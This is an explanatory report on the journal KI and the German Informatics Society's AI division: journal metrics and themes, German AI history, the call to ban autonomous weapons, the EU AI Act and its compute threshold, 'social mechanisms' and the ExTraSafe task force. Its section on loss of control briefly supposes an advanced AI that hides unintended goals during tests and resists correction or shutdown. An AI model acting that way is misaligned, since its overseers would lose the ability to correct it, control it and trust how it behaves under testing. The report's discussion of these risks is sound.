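
In mid-2025 the publisher's page for *KI* listed a 2023 impact factor of 2.8, a median of 23 days from submission to first decision, and 212,900 downloads in 2024.

The impact factor is an average over recent articles:

impact factor for 2023 = citations in 2023 to the journal's 2021 and 2022 volumes ÷ number of research and review articles in those volumes

A value of 2.8 therefore means an average of nearly three citations per article in that year. A few much-cited surveys can raise a small journal's average considerably, so the value does not measure the quality of any one article. The numerator also includes citations to editorials and similar short items, which are normally left out of the denominator, and this journal prints many short items. The figure over five years instead of two was 2.6.

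TU Dresden gives a more recent number, a 2024 CiteScore of 7.3 from the database Scopus. CiteScore counts four years of citations to four years of publications, so its higher value does not mean the journal's influence has more than doubled.

Half of all manuscripts received a first decision within 23 days. A first decision can be an editor's rejection without outside review, so this median does not measure how long a full review takes or how long an accepted article takes to appear. Bibel's 2020 article, which had two anonymous reviewers, was accepted 89 days after submission and appeared online nine days later.

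### The themes of 2025 and 2026

Half of the 2025 volume dealt with how organisations run their routine work. dblp's *Künstliche Intelligenz, Volume 39* (2025) lists these issues:

- March: AI in precision medicine, which means choosing treatments to suit the individual patient. Articles covered predicting how a patient will respond to a treatment, reconstructing the course of a disease, and analysing brain scans.
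- June and September: business process management in the era of AI. The nine main articles included work on airport operations, on allocating scarce resources and on finding causes in records of past processes.
- December: an open issue without a theme. Its subjects ranged from finding polyps in colonoscopy images to running language models on small devices and getting people to learn their way around instead of relying on navigation aids.

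For the following period, the editors called for articles on AI in the energy sector, with a deadline of 1 August 2025, according to Springer's *Journal updates*. No 2025 issue had that theme, so an issue on it could appear in 2026 at the earliest. Special issues on quantum AI and on healthcare and the public sector had already appeared by then.

The volume also shows the journal's close ties to the division and its conference. Ute Schmid and Diedrich Wolter, both past programme chairs of the conference, co-wrote an article on the VoLL-KI project with ten others. Ulrich Furbach co-wrote the essay that closes the December issue.

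### How much it publishes on explanation, safety and ethics

Such work is rare in the journal, and most of it concerns explanation. The 2025 volume has 33 contributions, not counting calls and corrections. Four (12%) have titles about interpretability, explanation, comprehensibility or trust, and none of the 33 mentions safety or ethics in its title.

Only one of the four is a long research article. In it, Ana Rocío Cárdenas Maita and three colleagues report how experts evaluated VisInter4PPM, a framework that uses process models to make predictions about business processes easier to interpret. The other three are short: a six-page interview on trust in medical algorithms, six pages on explainable process analysis, and five pages on extracting comprehensible knowledge from programs that learn to play games. A further article has "alignment" in its title. In process analysis, the word means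 matching a recorded sequence of events to a model of how the process should run, and is unrelated to making AI systems follow human intentions.

A count of titles misses articles that discuss these questions in passing. The precision medicine issue's call for papers, for instance, described AI methods that explain a recommended therapy to both doctor and patient.

Explanation, safety and ethics were also rare as themes in other years. Gesellschaft für Informatik lists 21 issues from 2010 to early 2015, on subjects such as space robotics, agriculture and social media, and none has any of those three themes. Springer's *Volumes and issues* lists ten issues for 2020 to 2022, counting double issues once, and one of them, the double issue that closed the 2022 volume, was on explainable AI. Including the four issues of 2025, one issue in 35 had such a theme.

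The journal once had a closer link to the social side of AI. Bonsiepen presented a GI specialist group on AI and society in a 1990 article, but the division has no group of that name today. Interviews and discussion pieces are now the obvious place for such questions, and the guidelines include the ethics of AI development as a possible interview topic.

### Two arguments about German AI

The journal's authors draw most on their own experience in discussion pieces about the field itself. One of these, Bibel's history of German AI, runs to the eight-page limit and makes a pointed argument about why Germany fell behind.

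Bibel examines the membership of two government advisory bodies that shaped West German computing in 1967 and 1968, one on data processing and one on degree courses in informatics. Five men sat on both, so 23 people held the 28 seats. Bibel finds that none of them, with the possible exception of Karl Steinbuch, had any expertise in the ideas from logic and the theory of universal computers on which AI rests. AI was then missing from both the 13 subject areas of the 1972 national research programme and the recommendations for university courses. AI researchers had to make up for the gap in teaching with their own spring school from 1982.

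The membership lists prove less than Bibel suggests. Hardly anyone in West Germany worked on AI in 1967, so the government had few specialists to choose from. The 1972 omissions are better evidence, because by then researchers at several German universities were working on AI and two international AI conferences had taken place.

Bürckert and Furbach had told much the same story in the anniversary issue, but with a happier ending. They describe how the outsiders of the 1970s became respected members of the profession with their own research centres, and ask, half in jest, where today's outsiders are. Both articles attribute the change largely to public money in the 1980s, after Japan's Fifth Generation computer programme alarmed Western governments.

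They differ on what followed. Bibel writes that few German results have been outstanding by international standards and that Germany may no longer be a good home for great scientists, but presents this as a thesis that still needs investigation. Bibel proposes more freedom for exceptional researchers, less time spent on grant applications, and a flagship project on logical reasoning. Logical reasoning is Bibel's own field, and the article does not compare it with other fields in which Germany might have a better chance.

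## What the division says and does about AI safety, ethics and regulation

The division has taken two public positions of its own on AI policy. In February 2019 it called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and in August 2024 it published a paper on generative AI and the European Union's AI Act. Most of its organised work on safety dates from 2026.

### Which papers are its own

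FBKI's website lists nine "AI Position Papers", but seven of them come from governments, EU bodies, a French politician or the German standards institute, DIN.

| Document | Date | Issued by |
|---|---|---|
| AI in education | no date | No author listed; one of the division's task forces works on the subject |
| Proposal for the AI Act | April 2021 | European Commission |
| Call to proscribe lethal autonomous weapons | February 2019 | The division and GI's Informatics and Society division |
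| German AI strategy | November 2018 | Federal government |
| Paper preparing that strategy | July 2018 | Federal government |
| Artificial Intelligence for Europe | April 2018 | European Commission |
| Report on a French and European AI strategy | March 2018 | Cédric Villani, mathematician and politician |
| The Age of Artificial Intelligence | March 2018 | European Political Strategy Centre, the Commission's think tank |
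| Quality requirements for AI modules | March 2018 | DIN |

The division's list credits *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* to the European Parliament, the Council and other bodies, but the European Commission wrote it and addressed it to them. The list attributes none of the nine papers to GI as a whole.

### The call to ban autonomous weapons

The two divisions demanded in the title of their 2019 paper that lethal autonomous weapon systems "should be proscribed under international law". A month earlier, Dahlmann and Dickow (2019) had defined these systems in *Präventive Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme*, a study for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, as weapons that need no human intervention to select and engage a target. This definition excludes drones whose remote pilots choose each target. Taken literally, it includes some air-defence systems that armies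 already use, so a treaty using it would need exceptions or narrower wording.

The German parliament's subcommittee on disarmament discussed lethal autonomous weapons with experts on 6 November 2019. Mölling (2019), in *LAWS Verbotsprozess und sicherheitspolitische Implikationen*, told the subcommittee that such weapons did not exist yet, and that the main moral and legal objection to them was that a machine, not a person, would decide whether to kill, based on its own experience or that of others. Altmann (2019), in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“*, argued that the international debate paid too little attention to military stability. If two opposing forces react at machine speed, a false alarm could turn into fighting before anyone can stop it.

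Critics of a ban on autonomous weapons object that nobody could verify it. A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and a software update can turn one into the other. A country that obeyed the ban might also lose to one that cheated. Supporters can reply that states could keep sealed records showing that a person ordered each attack, for inspectors to check afterwards. They can also point to the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which has no inspection system but has still made such weapons unacceptable to almost every state. Any military advantage lasts only until the other side has the same weapons, and then both sides risk accidental escalation.

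The reply about advantage is more convincing. Checking records after an attack would not stop a state from secretly preparing autonomous software for war, so a ban would depend partly on trust.

The division also supports the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, which the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published in 2018. Signatories promise not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons. Researchers and companies can keep this promise without a treaty, but it binds only those who sign.

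The 2019 demand was close to the German government's declared policy. FIfF, an association of computer professionals who work for peace, quoted the coalition agreement, in which the governing parties rejected autonomous weapons outside human control and said they wanted to outlaw them worldwide. The division lists FIfF's 2019 conference among the events it supports.

Countries have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to IMI (2019), a German anti-militarist organisation, they set up a group of government experts in 2016, which has met since 2017. In 2023 the convention's members asked the group to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to their review conference in 2026. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block a ban.

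### From the draft AI Act to the paper of August 2024

The division said little of its own about the AI Act while the EU was negotiating it. Its list links to the Commission's April 2021 draft without comment. When the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023, the division posted a short news item, FBKI's *European Parliament*, which linked to the Parliament's announcement and the legislative file but gave no opinion.

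The division published its own paper on 1 August 2024, the day the Act entered into force. The Parliament and the member states had agreed on the content in December 2023, and the EU Council had given its final approval on 21 May 2024, according to the timeline by Plattform Lernende Systeme (2024), a German expert network on AI. The paper therefore came too late to change the original law, but it could still influence how authorities apply the Act and how the EU revises it.

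In its announcement, FBKI says that studying and designing interactions between people and agents, which are systems that act on a person's behalf, is part of the core of AI research. The division calls these interactions social mechanisms. It wants researchers to prove the mechanisms' properties and lawmakers to base regulation on them. Ralf Möller, the division's speaker, said that limiting a technology's performance or regulating by a system's architecture seemed "neither expedient nor possible across the board". He said authorities should instead assess the social context in which people use a system.

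GI's press release that day also pointed to papers by other GI bodies. The social mechanism argument belongs to the division, not to GI as a whole.

### How a social mechanism works

The search for a flat in a large city is a simple example.

1. People have goals. Two hundred people want the same flat, and the landlord wants a reliable tenant.
2. They hand part of the work to agents. The applicants' agents find listings and write applications, and the landlord's agent ranks them.
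3. Rules connect the agents' actions to a result. On this housing website, anyone can send any number of applications, and the landlord's agent ranks them by the income each applicant states.
4. People and agents adapt. Agents that apply everywhere and exaggerate incomes get more viewings, so other applicants switch to agents that do the same.
5. The result affects everyone. The landlord receives thousands of applications, trusts none of them and rents to an acquaintance. People who applied honestly or had no agent lose out too.

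Each applicant's agent did what its user wanted, and the harm came from the rules and the combined effect of everyone using agents. Weaker AI would not have prevented it, because even a simple program can send thousands of form letters. The same language model could write birthday invitations without causing this problem, which supports regulating AI by context.

Economists study such rules in a field called mechanism design. One common aim is that no participant should gain by lying:

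uᵢ(g(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(g(rᵢ, t₋ᵢ))

Here tᵢ is applicant i's true income, rᵢ is any false figure the applicant could give, and t₋ᵢ stands for the other applicants' figures. The rule g picks a tenant based on all the figures, and uᵢ measures how good that choice is for applicant i. If the inequality holds for every applicant, every false figure and everything the others might report, honesty is at least as good as lying. It fails on the housing website because a higher stated income improves an applicant's rank. If the website required proof of income, applicants would gain nothing by giving a false figure.

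*Zum Selbstverständnis der Wissenschaft der Künstlichen Intelligenz* ("On how the science of AI understands itself"), an essay in the University of Hamburg's repository, applies this idea to ethics. The essay, which is not a statement by the division, argues that moral guidelines for developers are not enough. It holds that the agents themselves must act ethically, and that they will do so only if the mechanism makes this a winning strategy for each of them. This complements work such as Singh's, which gives a program a moral rule but does not examine whether the program benefits from following it.

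### The AI Act's compute threshold

Most of the AI Act already follows the context of use. The European Parliament's press release on the December 2023 deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists bans on social scoring and on AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities. Plattform Lernende Systeme explains that the stricter rules for high-risk AI apply to products, such as medical devices, and to standalone systems in listed areas of use.

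The main exception concerns general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The Act presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Its developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

A common estimate of training compute for language models is:

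operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Training one with 120 billion parameters on the same text takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which exceeds it.

The threshold has practical advantages. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, but nobody can list all the later uses of a general-purpose model. Models trained with more compute have usually been more capable, including at dangerous tasks such as cyberattacks. The developer is also in the best position to test the model and correct a fault once, before thousands of companies build products on it. A rule based only on the context of use would leave this work to customers who cannot see how the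 model was trained.

Training compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Better methods and data let developers build equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. A model can also become more capable by using more compute when it answers, which the training total doesn't include. And a small model that decides who receives medical treatment may do more harm than a large one that summarises novels.

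The threshold is easier to defend as a way to choose which models to examine first, and the Act largely uses it this way. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk for other reasons, including how many people and businesses use it. The threshold does not limit a model's performance or refer to its architecture, so Möller's objection does not strictly apply to it. But the division's broader demand that regulation be based on social mechanisms conflicts with a threshold that does not depend on how people use a model.

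In the flat example, an agent that writes rental applications would probably count as low-risk under the Act, but the harm appears only when thousands of people use one. Rules that classify each system separately can miss this harm, even if they classify by use. The division's concept is most useful here because it draws attention to the combined effect.

Experts also disagree about how well the rest of the Act works. Science Media Center, which puts journalists in touch with researchers, held a briefing on the Act in early 2026. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, supported the Act's risk-based approach but called its definition of an AI system completely unclear. The Commission had drafted the Act before ChatGPT came out, and Wendehorst doubted that the later changes for generative AI were enough or that the Act was ready for AI agents. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in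 Deggendorf, said that some companies avoided AI altogether because they feared the rules. He wanted professional associations to help write short checklists for each industry, a job that would suit GI's divisions.

Under the Act's original timetable, the duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Most rules for high-risk systems were also due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of a wider revision, the "digital omnibus". The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most other rules. A German draft law of autumn 2025 gave the main role to the Federal Network Agency. At the briefing, Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), said the draft might break EU law because the Act assigns sensitive areas such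 as policing and biometrics to the data protection authorities.

### From the idea to a test for AI systems

Social mechanisms have since become a research subject in the division, which has a specialist group on Agentic Systems and Social Mechanisms. In the plan for a workshop on the same themes at the 2026 conference, *First Workshop on Agentic AI Systems, Welfare, Social Mechanisms, and Multi-Agent Ecosystems*, Özcep (2026) asked how autonomous agents should act among people and institutions, and how to ensure that they do. The planned topics included logics for checking agents' decisions, ways to resolve conflicts between agents, formal approaches to aligning AI with human intentions, and ways to bring agents into public institutions without weakening democracy.

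The organisers cancelled the workshop. Susanne Draheim, Ulrich Furbach and Ralf Möller, now at the University of Hamburg, still presented a short paper from this work, "Evaluating AI as Part of Social Mechanisms", at the main conference. All three had been on the workshop's programme committee, and Furbach was to have given its keynote.

*Toward Testing AI*, a related technical report by Draheim, Furbach and Möller (2026), proposes a way to evaluate such systems. It first uses mechanism design to model how people and agents interact over time, then uses sociology to examine what the interaction causes, which norms it involves and how it affects the group.

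Their main contribution is an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine succeeds if people cannot tell it from a human. Draheim and colleagues argue that a machine can pass such a test without being useful or good for anyone. Their own test builds on the American sociologist Susan Leigh Star, who proposed in 1989 to judge AI by how well it serves a community, and named the idea after the French sociologist Émile Durkheim. It has two central questions:

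- Does the system strengthen organic solidarity, the cohesion of people who do different work and depend on one another?
- Does it contribute to anomie, a state in which shared norms lose their force?

In the flat example, the agents would do badly on both counts. Landlords and applicants stop trusting one another, and honest applications disappear.

The test addresses harms that a test of a single model cannot detect. It is harder to use in law, though Draheim and colleagues want it to help prepare for regulation. Social cohesion changes slowly and for many reasons, so it would be difficult to prove that one system had weakened it. A regulator may also have to decide before a product goes on sale, when it has not yet had any social effects. Simulations or limited trials could help, but they would have to predict how people adapt, the least predictable part of the mechanism.

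### Explainability, transparency and safety

The division's new ExTraSafe task force takes a more technical approach. Its first workshop, also planned as its first annual meeting, had two 90-minute sessions at KI 2026 on the afternoon of 11 August 2026. The call for submissions invited research papers of up to eight pages and short contributions meant to start a debate.

According to RC Trust's *Daniel Neider contributes to ExTraSafe workshop and invites research on trustworthy AI* (2026), the workshop was to bring together AI researchers, legal experts, specialists in human-AI interaction and people who use AI in practice. Its questions included:

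- how AI systems can comply with new laws
- how practitioners can ensure safety in areas such as healthcare
- how to adapt explanations to different users
- how to measure whether a system is really transparent and safe

Daniel Neider, one of the organisers, holds a chair at TU Dortmund for the verification of machine learning. Verification means proving that a system has a certain property. For an image classifier f, an image x and a small limit ε, one such property is:

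f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

This means that no image change smaller than the limit can alter the classifier's answer. A tool such as DeepBench tests a sample of distorted images, while a proof covers every change within the limit. But the proof does not show that the original answer was right, and it does not cover larger changes. Such proofs also become very difficult for large networks.

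RC Trust, a research centre where Neider is a principal investigator, argues that explanations need guarantees of this kind to justify trust. An explanation can sound convincing and still misdescribe how the system reached its answer, while a correct proof may mean little to a patient or a judge, so it makes sense to combine the two fields in one task force.

### Loss of control over advanced AI

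In ExTraSafe, safety mainly concerns systems that make mistakes, cannot explain their decisions or break the law. Other researchers worry about losing control of advanced AI. A very capable system might pursue goals its developers did not intend, hide them during tests and resist correction. The methods for addressing these problems overlap, since a reliable explanation of a model's reasoning could expose a hidden goal. But verification requires a precise statement of the property to prove, and nobody has a complete formal definition of "remains under human control". Legal compliance also relies on an operator being able to change the system or switch it off, and that ability might be lost.

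*Zum Selbstverständnis der Wissenschaft der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, which uses GPT-4 as an example of a current model, describes the spread of manipulation by AI as a present danger to democracy. Its writer is more sceptical about a "singularity", the point at which AI becomes more intelligent than people, and argues that systems were not yet increasing their own intelligence and that every agent has limited time and memory. The second argument is weak because people have the same limits, which rule out perfect intelligence but not intelligence far above the human level.

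The essay nevertheless warns of serious consequences if people lose control over how automatic systems set their goals. Its writer, following past keynote speaker Stuart Russell, wants researchers to build systems that are provably compatible with human interests. In this approach, an agent pursues people's preferences, not its own, and is always somewhat unsure what they are, so it has a reason to keep observing people and to accept correction. Many workshop topics on social mechanisms, including alignment and agents' preferences, are close to these ideas.

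The division itself has published no statement on loss of control on its news page, where the top item in October 2026 was still an award for Ute Schmid's work in explaining AI to the public. That does not show whether its members consider the risk large or small. Members had a chance to discuss the division's public positions at the general meeting in Bremen on 12 August 2026, since the agenda in *FBKI General Assembly 2026* (Möller and Steen, 2026) included statements and press releases.
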